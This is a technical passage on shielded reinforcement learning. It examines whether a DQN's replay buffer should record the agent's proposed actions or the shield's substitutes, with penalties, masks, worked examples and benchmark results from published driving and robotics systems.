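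A penalty of only 1 works in all three cases if the agent subtracts it from the real reward and keeps the real next state. Dash is then worth 0 when braking earns 1, and −31 when braking earns −30. The designer does not have to guess how bad things can get, because the estimate is based on the substitute's real outcome. The alternative is to make the invented outcome much worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as one the agent can never leave, with the same penalty at every step. It derives how large that penalty must be for every unsafe action to rank below every safe one. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 10 at every step forever is worth −100, well below −20.

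The table gives the agent's value for A and the action it proposes in B, once the estimates have settled. In both penalty rows, the agent also stores the executed record.

| What the agent stores and masks | Brake 1, turn 2 | Brake 1, turn 0.5 | Brake −30, turn −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.8, turn | 0.9, brake | −18, turn |
| Executed record, no mask | 4.5, dash | 4.5, dash | 4.5, dash |
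| Executed record, target masked | 1.8, dash | 0.9, dash | −18, dash |
| Executed record, choice masked | 4.5, turn | 4.5, brake | 4.5, turn |
| Executed record, both masked | 1.8, turn | 0.9, brake | −18, turn |
| Proposed record | 1.8, turn | 0.9, dash or brake | −18, turn |
| Fictitious transition at −10 | 1.8, turn | 0.9, brake | −9, dash |
| Penalty of 1, real next state | 1.8, turn | 0.9, brake | −18, turn |

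Two rows are correct throughout, but their agents behave differently once the shield is removed. The masks depend on the shield's list of allowed actions. Without that list, the agent that stores executed actions chooses dash, because its estimate of 5 for that action was never updated. The agent with the small penalty still avoids dash.

### Estimates that no record corrects

In a deep Q-network, the estimate for dash would not stay at 5, because the actions share weights. Each update for brake or turn also changes the output for dash, and no record corrects it. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value* (2024) measured these unintended changes in Double DQN, a variant of DQN that chooses the best next action with one network and values it with another. On a set of miniature Atari games, the changes grew with the number of updates, until the highest-valued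 action had changed in over 20% of cases. Those agents had no shield and could try every action.

Side effects can also reinforce themselves. Suppose that every increase of 1 in the value of A raises the output for dash in B by 0.3, because the network represents the two states similarly. The unmasked target then raises A towards 4.5, which raises dash, which raises the target again. If A starts at 0 and nothing else changes the output for dash, A settles at about 6.2 and dash at about 6.8. If each increase of 1 in A raised dash by more than 1.11, both would grow without limit. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes this "vicious loop" in offline Q-learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot act to gather more.

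The maximum makes the problem worse because it favours overestimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the resulting error spreads to the estimates for earlier states. Masking the target breaks the loop in the example, since A rises only to 1.8. But the estimate for dash still drifts up to about 5.5, so the mask must also be applied when the agent chooses an action.

An agent that can act freely usually corrects such errors because, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, it tries the actions it overrates and observes the results. Offline agents cannot do this, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason their errors accumulate. A shielded agent that stores executed actions falls between the two. It can test brake and turn freely, but when it proposes dash, the reward updates the estimate for brake. Storing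 proposed actions restores the correction, because the low reward of 1 then lowers the estimate for dash. This is an inference from how the records work, and the experiments on offline learning show how much losing the correction could matter.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents on a simulated hopping robot. Only one controlled the robot, but both learned from the same records with the same algorithm. The agent without control did worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney repeated the comparison with Double DQN on 57 Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their passive agent received the same batches in the same order as the active one and differed only in its initial weights. After 100 million steps, the two ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average. In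 about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew as training continued.

Two of their follow-up tests bear on what a mask can do. In the first, they gave the passive agent learning targets computed by the active agent's network. This eliminated the overestimation, but the passive agent still played poorly in all but the easiest games. Correcting the targets was not enough to ensure good choices, just as masking the target alone leaves the agent in B proposing dash. In the second, they removed the maximum from the target by training with Sarsa. The estimates were accurate for common actions but poor for rare ones, and performance collapsed when a policy chose the action with the highest estimate. A shielded agent that uses Sarsa-style targets to avoid listing the allowed actions should therefore still mask its choice.

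They also found that letting the passive agent generate 10% to 20% of its own data greatly reduced the problem, and that an even split eliminated it. A shielded agent generates all of its own data, so it should do much better than these passive agents on allowed actions. But if its buffer stores only executed actions, it gets no data about blocked ones, however long it trains.

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) trained agents on data similar to records of executed actions, collected by a fixed policy restricted to safe actions. On FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes in the ice, the table entries for unsafe actions stayed at their initial value of zero, and ordinary Q-learning overrated squares near the holes. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the standard discrete-action methods tested included DQN, and most of them were unstable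 or failed to learn. However, the policy that collected the data never changed, so the agents could not test their value estimates for safe actions either. The results don't show how much of the difficulty came from that limitation and how much from the absence of unsafe actions.

Their remedy is a softer version of the masked maximum. It replaces the ordinary maximum in the target with

λ · ln [sum over b of π(b | s′) · exp(Q(s′, b)/λ)]

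where π(b | s′) is roughly how often the safe policy takes action b, and λ sets how far the agent may depart from that policy. Unsafe actions keep a small positive weight. In the worked example, take λ = 1 and give dash a weight of 0.01 and the other two actions 0.495 each. With dash at 5, the target for A is about 1.7, close to the correct 1.8. With dash at 10, it is 4.9. A soft mask therefore contains moderate overestimates and lets large ones through, while a strict mask ignores the estimate for dash whatever its size.

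### Near-ties and the spread of penalties

Storing the proposed action gives the network a target for the blocked action, but that target may be very close to the value of a good action. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, measured the consequences in a Double DQN whose environment rejected forbidden actions. A rejected action earned no reward and left the agent in the same state, so its value was the discount factor times the best value in that state. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, that is only 1% below the best value.

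In a maze where only 3 of 15 actions were valid in any given room, the agent reached the exit about 20% of the time and kept repeating forbidden actions. Seurin and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that pushes the value of a forbidden action below the values of all valid ones by a margin of 0.1. With this term, the agent proposed fewer forbidden actions and learned near-optimal behaviour faster. This is direct evidence from an agent whose actions a safeguard could refuse, but staying put after a refusal is a special case of substitution. If the substitute instead made progress on the task, the gap between the values of forbidden and valid actions could be wider, or there could be no gap.

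*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) suggests that small gaps between action values cause trouble because a small approximation error can reverse the values' order. An algorithm that widened the gaps made the agent's preferred action change less often. By that reasoning, a shielded DQN needs a penalty larger than the network's errors, not just larger than zero.

A larger penalty also has a drawback, because the network may apply it to states where the action is safe. In the water tank, suppose that opening the valve is worth about 12 just below the shield's limit of 93 litres. If a fictitious transition gives opening a value of −100 just above the limit, the network has to represent a drop of 112 over a tiny change in the water level. Until it learns to do so, it will probably underestimate the value of opening the valve at 92 litres too. With a squared loss, the first such record also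 produces a gradient 112 times as large as an error of 1 would, unless the implementation limits the size of errors.

Underestimates are slow to disappear. An agent corrects an overestimate by trying the action, but it takes an action it underrates only when exploring at random. The penalty could therefore leave the agent too cautious near the boundary for a long time. A record of the proposed action with a penalty should do less harm, because it keeps the substitute's future value. With a penalty of 1, the value for opening just above 93 litres would be about 11, and the network would have only a small step to fit. Some spread of the penalty to nearby levels is useful, because if the shield blocks opening at 95 litres, it will also block it at 96, and the agent can learn this without proposing it there.

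These effects on neighbouring states are inferred from how networks generalise, but related work confirms that the size of a penalty matters. *ROSARL* (2023) studies penalties for unsafe states that the agent actually enters. It notes that small penalties leave behaviour unsafe while large ones can slow learning, and derives the smallest penalty that suffices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) tested agents with a safeguard and continuous actions. It keeps penalties in a separate network that takes the unsafe action as input, while the network for task rewards takes the safe one, so a penalty cannot distort the task values directly. The best penalty size still depended on the task. On a quadrotor, only larger penalties gave stable training and fewer interventions, whereas a small one worked best on a navigation task in which safety and performance conflicted.

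### The mix of records in a batch

In a table, how often a record appears affects only the speed of learning. A network fits all its records with the same weights, so common records influence the result more. Fujimoto and colleagues list the mismatch between the buffer and the current policy as a separate source of error. Even with enough data, the estimates may be poor for actions that the policy prefers but the buffer rarely contains.

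A shield can skew the mix of records severely. Suppose the agent prefers dash in B and explores with ε = 0.1, choosing evenly among the three actions. It proposes dash on 93% of visits, and the shield brakes each time. If the agent stores executed actions, 97% of its entries from B are for braking and 3% are for turning, so a batch of 32 drawn entirely from B would contain about one record of the best action. If the agent also adds a penalty record for each intervention, penalty records make up 48% of its entries from B, and turning falls below 2%.

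The proportions reverse once the penalties have taught the agent to prefer turning. It then proposes dash on only 3% of visits, and the older penalty records gradually leave the buffer. With few of those records left, the estimate for dash may drift up until the agent proposes dash again. Nobody seems to have measured this cycle in shielded agents, but Seurin and colleagues cite work by Lipton and others in which deep agents periodically returned to dangerous states after forgetting about them.

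Penalizing blocked actions whether or not the agent proposes them can prevent the fading. The "informed shield" in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this by sending a deep Q-learning agent a negative reward for every blocked action each time it enters a state that has any. In the example, every visit to B would then produce a penalty for dash. But a state with many blocked actions would fill the buffer with penalties. Some systems control the proportion of penalties directly by keeping separate buffers.

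### Returns over several steps

The learning targets so far use one real reward and then an estimate. Many versions of DQN instead add up the rewards from n consecutive steps before using an estimate, so that news of a reward reaches earlier states faster. The target for the first action in the sequence becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ · max over b of Q(s′, b)

where s′ is the state after n steps. This target depends on what the agent did at every step after the first, including steps where the shield intervened.

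In the example with brake at 1 and turn at 2, suppose that the agent proposes dash in B and the shield brakes. The two-step target for A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, half the correct value. Ghanem and Ghogho (2026), in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for the shortfall in a deterministic environment. For every action after the first, it adds the discounted gap between the value of the best action and the value of the one taken. Braking is worth 1 less than turning and comes one step later, so the shortfall is 0.9. (*Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same kind of sum for two deterministic policies.)

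Relabelling the record in B does not change this target, because the target uses the later steps' rewards but not their recorded actions. The longer target does avoid the inflated estimate for dash. With executed records and no mask, the estimated value of A is 4.5 with a one-step target and 0.93 with a two-step target under the mix of actions given above. This replaces a large overestimate with an underestimate, and the agent still proposes dash in B.

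Penalties can also distort two-step targets. In a one-step target, the maximum over the actions in B keeps the penalty for dash from affecting A. A two-step target has no maximum in B, so including a penalty of 1 in the stored reward lowers the target for A from 0.9 to 0. If the designer puts a fictitious transition worth −10 into the sequence, the target is −9. The agent would learn to avoid A, although B has a good safe action. It is therefore safer to store penalties as separate one-step records and leave the real rewards in the sequence.

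Algorithms can correct for outdated actions by reweighting or cutting off later rewards according to how likely the current policy is to take the same actions. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) notes that without such a correction, a multi-step target is unbiased only for sequences generated by the policy under evaluation. For a shielded agent, the correction must use the probability of the proposed action. If the current policy always proposes dash and the shield replaces it with brake, the policy gives brake a probability of zero. An algorithm that looks up the executed action would then discard the rest of the sequence, even though this policy leads to braking under the shield.

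DQN-style agents commonly skip the correction, as *Gated Q-learning* (2026) observes, and *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton, 2019) notes that uncorrected n-step Q-learning still achieves impressive results. This is less reassuring for a shielded agent. Without a shield, the later actions in a sequence are mostly ones a recent version of the agent preferred. A shield's fixed fallback action may be much worse than anything the agent would choose, and it recurs for as long as the agent keeps proposing blocked actions.

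Ghanem and Ghogho reduce the bias by giving more weight to targets above the current estimate than to targets below it. They used weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on 27 manipulation and navigation tasks, without a shield, and matched a more elaborate method overall. In the worked example, those weights would raise the value of A only from 0.93 to 1.01, because one sequence in 30 includes the turn. Getting the agent to stop proposing dash helps more, because its new sequences will then mostly include the turn and the value of A can rise towards 1.8.

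## What published systems and software store

*Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) describes an agent built by engineers at Ford that stores its penalties in separate one-step records, as the calculation for multi-step returns implies it should. The paper gives the algorithm line by line, so a reader can trace where each action is stored. A working system like this shows that a choice of record can succeed, but seldom that the choice caused the success, because published experiments usually vary the shield, the planner or the sampling without changing the records.

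### A driving agent with two buffers

The agent drives a simulated car around a three-lane loop with up to 30 other cars nearby. Once a second it chooses one of 12 actions, each combining a speed command (accelerate, maintain, brake or brake hard) with a lane command (stay, move left or move right). A Double DQN estimates the Q-values from 27 measurements, most of them the distances and relative speeds of the six nearest cars.

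The shield rejects any lane change that would leave the highway. It also requires the distance to another car, minus three seconds of travel at the closing speed, to be more than 15 metres. If the agent breaks the distance rule while catching up with the car ahead, the shield sets the speed command according to the time left before a collision. It brakes hard at two seconds or less, brakes at up to three seconds, and otherwise maintains speed.

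Suppose that a slower car is 25 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. Three seconds of closing would use up 30 metres, so the rule fails, and with 2.5 seconds left the shield brakes. If the agent proposed "accelerate", the algorithm handles the step as follows:

1. The agent stores "accelerate" in a *collision buffer*, with a fixed collision reward and no next state.
2. It overwrites "accelerate" with "brake" and carries out the new action.
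3. It observes the next state and computes the ordinary reward.
4. If the car has not collided, the agent stores "brake" with that reward and next state in a *safe buffer*. If the car has collided despite the shield, "brake" goes into the collision buffer with the collision reward.
5. The agent draws a batch from both buffers. The learning target for a collision record is the collision reward alone, while the target for a safe record includes future value as usual.

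An intervention therefore normally adds two transitions to the buffer, a fictitious one for the blocked action and a real one for the substitute that was executed. The maximum in the Q-learning target is still taken over all 12 actions, so the agent relies on the penalties to keep blocked actions from inflating it. This works only if the collision reward is lower than the value of every safe action. The ordinary reward has three parts, each between −1 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.9, so any collision reward below −30 would be low enough. The paper's list of parameters does not include the collision reward that the agent used.

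In one of three comparisons relevant to the design, Nageshrao and colleagues trained the same network with and without the shield. The shielded agent converged after about 2,000 episodes, while the unshielded agent never learned a decent policy and always ended in a collision. Removing the shield also removed the substitute actions and the penalties for blocked actions, so any of these changes could explain the gap. Episodes also end at a collision, so an unshielded agent has less driving to learn from.

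Another experiment compared the two buffers with prioritised experience replay, which samples records more often when the network's error on them is large. The two buffers gave a marginally better policy. This tested how the agent samples its records, not which action it stores in them.

The last comparison comes closer to testing the penalties. After training, one agent kept adding its blocked actions to the collision buffer and updating its network at a lower learning rate, while another agent's network was frozen. Over 30,000 episodes, interventions became less frequent for the first agent but not for the second. This fits the prediction that penalty records teach an agent to stop proposing blocked actions. However, the frozen agent did no further learning at all, so the result cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of extra training. Interventions never fell to zero, which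 Nageshrao and colleagues attribute to approximation errors in the network and the rigidity of the safety rules.

### Penalties for collisions that have not happened

Several of the same researchers then extended the collision buffer to cover predicted accidents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019). They kept the rule-based shield and added a recurrent neural network that predicts the next several states. If any predicted state breaks the distance rule, the agent stores the action, the predicted next state and a large penalty in the collision buffer.

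This extra penalty applies to the action the car has just executed, so the same action can appear in both buffers for the same moment, once with its real outcome and once with a penalty. After an intervention, the agent may penalise both actions, "accelerate" because the shield blocked it and "brake" because the network predicts trouble two seconds later.

When the two buffers hold conflicting records for the same action, the sampling rule determines how much each record affects the estimate. Baheri and colleagues draw equally from the two buffers, whatever their sizes. If the safe buffer holds ten times as many records as the collision buffer, each penalty record is sampled ten times as often as each safe one. Suppose each buffer holds one record of braking in a given state, with a target of −1 in the safe buffer and −10 in the collision buffer. A table entry trained on both settles at about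 −9.2, whereas with buffers of equal size it would settle at −5.5. The estimate for one action therefore depends on how many penalties the agent has collected elsewhere, and it shifts as the buffers fill.

Such penalties may still help by discouraging actions that pass the shield's check but lead towards danger, though they can also discourage harmless actions when the prediction is wrong. To test the idea, Baheri and colleagues trained three agents for 3,500 episodes: one with the shield and the prediction network, one with the shield alone, and one with neither. The agent with both earned more reward during training than the agent with only the shield. It also had fewer collisions in 3,000 test runs, although collisions became more common for both agents as traffic increased.

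This experiment varies the contents of the buffer, because the prediction network affects training only by adding penalties for executed actions. But both shielded agents stored the same kinds of record for blocked actions, so the drop in collisions is no evidence for or against storing those records. It is also unclear from the description whether the prediction network was active during the test runs.

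In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network*, Baheri (2020) replaced the single prediction with three predictions of how the traffic might behave. The agent adds a penalty if any of them contains a collision. Half of each batch comes from each buffer. The target for every collision record is the penalty alone, so the predicted next state in the record has no effect on training.

The pseudocode of this later version has no step that replaces an unsafe action. The agent executes every action it proposes and then stores it as safe or as a collision, so the proposed and executed actions are always the same. Baheri compared agents that predicted no futures, one future and three futures, in traffic of 6 to 24 cars. Predicting three futures gave higher rewards and fewer collisions. This result supports the better prediction model, and perhaps penalising predicted accidents, but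 it does not show how to record a shield's interventions.

### Paired records with a better substitute

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pairing for simulated robots with continuous actions. Its method starts from an existing kind of shield that relies on a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Before the robot moves, the shield predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and simulates the backup policy from there. If the backup policy could no longer bring the robot to safety, the shield rejects the action.

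The agent then stores the blocked action with a large negative reward and an empty next state. Next, a planner searches five steps ahead for the safe sequence of actions with the highest reward, adding the agent's Q-value at the end of the sequence to account for later rewards. The robot carries out the first action of that sequence, and the agent stores the transition in the same buffer. The backup policy, which in the older method would take over as soon as an action was blocked, acts only if the planner finds no safe sequence.

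On eight tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per episode after training with the planner, compared with about 90 times with the older method. These figures are averages of the paper's results for each task and match the 76% reduction in its abstract, but its text gives different averages, 24.7 and 124.1. Returns with the planner were higher on seven tasks and equal on the other. In many cases the older method needed more interventions as training went on, because the agent explored less, headed straight for its goal and met the same obstacles again.

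Banerjee and colleagues credit the planner, the component they set out to change. They did not compare different choices of which action to store, but a planner also changes what a record of the executed action contains. The agent learns the value of braking from a record in which the shield brakes, while a record in which the planner steers around the obstacle gives it an example of a good action that it might not have tried by itself.

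In the two-state example, a shield that replaced "dash" with "turn" instead of "brake" would have added a record of the best action each time it intervened. The value of storing executed actions therefore depends partly on how well the shield chooses them.

### One label per buffer, or one per purpose

Some systems add no penalty for a blocked action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 11 DQNs, called experts, each with its own replay buffer. One expert chooses among all four actions: go faster, go slower, hold speed or change lane. Four experts each lack one of these actions, and six each lack two. If the shield rejects the first expert's choice, an expert that lacks the rejected action chooses next. If the shield rejects that choice too, an expert that lacks both rejected actions chooses.

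The transition goes into the buffer of the expert that supplied the executed action, and the algorithm stores nothing for the rejected proposals. The proposed and executed actions are therefore the same within each expert's buffer, so no record needs relabeling.

The drawback is that the first expert learns nothing from an intervention, not even the value of the substitute action. Its learning target takes the maximum over all four actions, including any the shield would block in the next state. The system can still act well because another expert makes the final choice, but the first expert's values may be too high, as they are when an agent masks actions only when choosing them and not in the learning target.

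Yan and colleagues tested the system in two-lane traffic where other cars sometimes forced their way into its lane. It completed 92.9% of test episodes without a collision, compared with 38.8% when they removed the experts. Removing the experts took out both the separate buffers and the whole mechanism for switching between action sets, so the result does not isolate the storage rule's effect.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses both labels in one algorithm. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also builds a model of its environment, here a table of what followed each action in each state. Between real steps, the agent updates its Q-values with transitions drawn from this model, so the model serves a similar purpose to a replay buffer, which Dyna-Q lacks.

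When the shield replaces an action, the agent records the outcome in its model under the *executed* action. When its preferred route is unsafe within the next few steps, the agent temporarily copies the nearby Q-values and simulates proposing various actions with the shield on. In this copy, it credits each *proposed* action with the outcome of its substitute. Both choices are correct because the model describes the unshielded process, while the temporary Q-values describe what the agent's proposals lead to under the shield. Jin and colleagues argue that these values converge to the optimal values under the shield if the model is complete, the environment does not change and the agent looks far enough ahead.

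The temporary copy also avoids the problem of outdated proposed records. In one test, a gate in a small maze stayed shut until the third time step. An agent that wrote the simulated results into its permanent Q-table could go on avoiding the gate after it opened. The agent with temporary values started on a detour, turned back when the gate opened, and reached the goal four steps sooner than an agent retrained in the changed maze. (A simple shield that waited at the gate did even better, because the gate happened to open soon.)

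Jin and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent looked, not which action it stored. In a maze with newly added obstacles, an agent that looked only at the current step got stuck in a loop, while one that looked one step further found the goal. They added the shield after ordinary training, so their results concern planning with a shield more than learning from its interventions.

### How common each record is

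A survey table by Krasowski and colleagues gives the type of record for most of the 21 methods it lists. Four of these are masking methods. The choice of record does not arise for masking with discrete actions, so the middle column of counts below omits these four. The last column counts only the remaining methods that use discrete actions, as a DQN does.

| Record | All 21 methods | Without masking | Without masking, discrete actions |
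|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed record | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Penalised proposed record | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Executed record | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Paired records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other or not given | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 13 non-masking methods whose stored action is known, 11 store the proposed action, with or without a penalty. This majority is weak guidance for a DQN because only three of the methods have discrete actions, and each stores something different. Hunt and colleagues store the proposed action, a 2020 method by Könighofer and others stores it with a penalty, and Alshiekh and colleagues store the executed action. Many of the other methods learn a policy directly, and a separate argument supports storing the proposed action when such methods are on-policy.

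The survey also stops in 2023, and its count of zero for paired records is misleading because its search required a word such as "safe" or "shield" in the title. It would therefore have missed the two-buffer driving agent of Nageshrao and colleagues. It lists Alshiekh and colleagues under executed records, although they also tried adding a punishment for the blocked action. Above all, the survey counts how often each method is used, not how well it performs. The same team tested performance separately in a benchmark.

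### How software makes the choice

Part of the habit may come from how programmers attach a shield to existing code. Most Python reinforcement learning libraries use a common interface, now maintained as Gymnasium, in which an environment is an object with a `step` function. The training program passes an action to `step` and gets back the next state, the reward, signals for the end of the episode and a dictionary of extra information. A *wrapper* is an object that encloses an environment and offers the same interface. Gymnasium includes a wrapper type that changes each action before passing it on, which makes it a natural place for a shield.

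In simplified form, a DQN then collects its data like this:

```
action = agent.choose(state)
next_state, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
buffer.add(state, action, reward, next_state, done)
```

If the tank's shield is a wrapper, `action` holds "open" when the program calls `step`. The wrapper sends "closed" to the tank instead and returns the resulting water level and reward. `action` is still "open" in the training program, so by default the last line stores the proposed action, "open", with the consequences of "closed".

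The DQN implementation in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms, stores the proposed action. It passes the agent's action to the environment and then adds the same action to the replay buffer. A wrapper can report the executed action in the info dictionary, but the library's standard buffer uses that dictionary only to check whether a time limit ended the episode. To store the executed action, a designer has to supply a modified buffer that reads it from the dictionary.

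The shield's position in the code determines which action is stored by default. Nageshrao and colleagues put their check inside the training loop, where it overwrites the proposed action before the program stores the transition. The algorithm of Banerjee and colleagues does the same. In both cases, the line that stores the transition saves the executed action, and the designers had to add another line to save the blocked one.

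A wrapper controls the reward that the agent receives, so it can subtract a penalty and turn every proposed record into a penalised one without any change to the learning code. It cannot add a second record, because each call to `step` produces only one. It also cannot create a fictitious transition without signalling the end of the episode, which would make the training program reset the environment. These limits may explain why the two types of record that a wrapper can produce are also the most common in the survey, but the survey does not record how each method was programmed.

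Other designers store the proposed action on purpose. Recovery RL, a method with a learned backup policy, treats the proposed action as if the environment had executed it, so interventions become part of the environment. The later *RECREG* argues that this does not resolve the problem. The objection is strongest while the backup policy is still learning, because the shield keeps changing.

### The advice to use the executed action

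Textbook advice conflicts with the software default. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of an agent that estimates values, learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. Könighofer and colleagues gave similar advice a year earlier. Bista's recommendation also allows the agent to store the blocked action, so both the two-buffer driving agent and an agent that stores only executed actions would satisfy it.

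A programmer who follows this advice in standard DQN code needs to add either a mask or a penalty record when changing the action label. In the two-state example, an agent with executed records and no mask overvalued state A, an error that the unmodified code would have avoided with its proposed records. The buffer must also store the blocked action if the programmer adds a penalty record, or the actions allowed in the next state if the programmer adds a mask, unless the program can get those allowed actions from the shield again during training.

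*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed and the executed action in every record, for an agent with continuous actions. The critic trains on the executed action. Its learning target uses the value of the next proposed action after that action has passed through the shield. In a DQN, storing both actions takes one extra integer per record. The designer can then build executed, proposed or penalised records from the same data and compare them, instead of choosing one type before collecting the data.

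## Experiments that change the record in Q-learning and DQN

Krasowski and colleagues changed only what the agent stored, keeping the task, shield and learning algorithm the same, a comparison missing for most published systems. Their benchmark covers five algorithm set-ups, only one of which is DQN, so an average over all five is a poor guide to what a DQN should store. In other Q-learning experiments, the agent always stores the executed action, and the experimenters vary what it learns about the blocked one.

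### The design of the benchmark

The agents learned to control a simulated inverted pendulum over 60,000 training steps and to fly a simulated quadrotor drone in two dimensions over 200,000 steps.

Three of the set-ups are off-policy methods with a replay buffer: DQN, which chooses from a list of actions, and TD3 and SAC, which output continuous actions. The other two are versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an on-policy method with no long-lived replay buffer. One version uses discrete actions and the other uses continuous actions.

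Krasowski and colleagues compared 12 arms for each set-up and task. Four used a shield that replaced blocked actions with random safe ones, and four used projection onto the nearest safe action. In each group of four, one arm stored executed records, one stored proposed records, one stored proposed records with a penalty, and one stored executed and penalised records in pairs. Two more arms used a fallback controller, one masked unsafe actions in advance, and one had no shield. Each arm was run with ten random seeds, giving 1,200 training runs in total across all set-ups and tasks.

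Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, reports the mean and standard deviation of the reward for every arm over 30 test episodes after training. The shield stayed on during these tests, and no shielded agent violated the safety rules. All rewards are negative, so values nearer to zero are better.

### The results for DQN

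On the pendulum, the choice of record made almost no difference to the DQN. Eleven of the 12 arms scored −0.07, and the arm with random substitutes and penalised records scored −0.09. The standard deviation was 0.07 or 0.08 in every arm. The shield never intervened during testing, and even the unshielded agent committed no violations, so the task was too easy to distinguish good records from bad ones.

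The quadrotor task was harder. The table gives the DQN's results, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Substitute | Record | Reward | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | Executed | −0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Random safe action | Proposed | −0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Random safe action | Penalised proposed | −0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Random safe action | Paired | −0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
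| Projection | Executed | −0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Projection | Proposed | −0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.24 |
| Projection | Penalised proposed | −0.05 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Projection | Paired | −0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Fallback controller | Proposed | −0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.10 |
| Fallback controller | Penalised proposed | −0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |

With random substitutes, all four records worked. The proposed record did slightly better than the executed one, by 0.02, although Krasowski and colleagues had suggested that executed records may suit off-policy methods better. That difference is small compared with the gap to the unshielded DQN, which averaged −0.24.

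With projection, storing the proposed action gave the worst results. The intervention rate has a standard deviation twice its mean, which suggests that a few very bad episodes produced the average. The figures would fit a shield that intervened on 60% of steps in a fifth of the episodes and never in the rest. If each of the ten trained agents contributed three test episodes, two failed training runs would be enough to produce this result.

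Such failures also occurred where the choice of record could not have caused them. The unshielded DQN had a violation rate of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.40, as would happen if a fifth of its episodes were unsafe from start to finish. The masked DQN, which had no blocked actions to record, earned −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.16, which also fits a fifth of episodes going badly. So the DQN may sometimes fail to learn this task. An experimenter would need around 40 runs per record, rather than ten, to detect a difference between a failure rate of one in five and a rate of zero.

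The masked DQN earned the lowest reward of any shielded DQN on this task, although the theory favours masking both the learning target and the choice of action. Because the spread is so wide, this is weak evidence that masking does harm, but it does not support the idea that masking works better in practice than storing a suitable record.

### Ties between blocked and safe actions

The results for the fallback controller and for discrete PPO make the projection result look less like chance. The theory predicts that if the agent stores proposed actions and the shield always substitutes the best safe action, a blocked action will tie with that safe action. Choosing the substitute at random usually breaks the tie, as does adding a penalty.

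The intervention rates on the quadrotor follow this prediction for both set-ups with discrete actions.

| Substitute | DQN, proposed | DQN, penalised | Discrete PPO, proposed | Discrete PPO, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fallback controller | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Projection | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Agents that stored the proposed action kept triggering the shield when the state and the proposal determined the substitute action, but they almost never triggered it when the substitute was random. Penalties brought the intervention rate close to zero in every case. For the DQN with a fallback controller, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the interventions were probably spread over many episodes rather than concentrated in a couple of failed runs.

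The ties lowered the DQN's reward only slightly, as expected while the shield is on. With the fallback controller, its reward was −0.07 with proposed records and −0.06 with penalised ones. The difference was larger for discrete PPO, at −0.34 against −0.19, so ties alone probably don't explain PPO's results.

The penalty was less effective with continuous actions. SAC with projection triggered the shield on 52% of steps with proposed records and on 49% with each of the other three. TD3 with projection triggered it on 26% to 28% of steps across all four records.

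### Why the average counts against executed records

Discrete PPO did far worse with a shield and executed records than with no shield. With executed records and random substitutes, it earned −0.42, and the shield intervened on 82% of steps. With proposed records, it earned −0.13, and the shield intervened on 2% of steps. Without a shield, it earned −0.11 and committed no violations.

This failure comes from on-policy learning. PPO assumes that its policy chose the recorded actions with the probabilities it assigned to them. A shield that relabels the actions breaks this assumption.

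In state B of the worked example, braking earns 1, turning earns 2, and the shield replaces "dash" with "brake". If the policy proposes "dash" with probability 0.9 and "brake" and "turn" with probability 0.05 each, the average reward is 1.05. A basic policy-gradient step changes each action's numerical preference in proportion to how often the action appears in the records and how far its reward is above or below the average. PPO starts from the same calculation but limits the size of its updates.

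| Action | Change with executed records | Change with proposed records |
|---|---|---|
| Dash | 0 | −0.045 |
| Brake | −0.0475 | −0.0025 |
| Turn | +0.0475 | +0.0475 |

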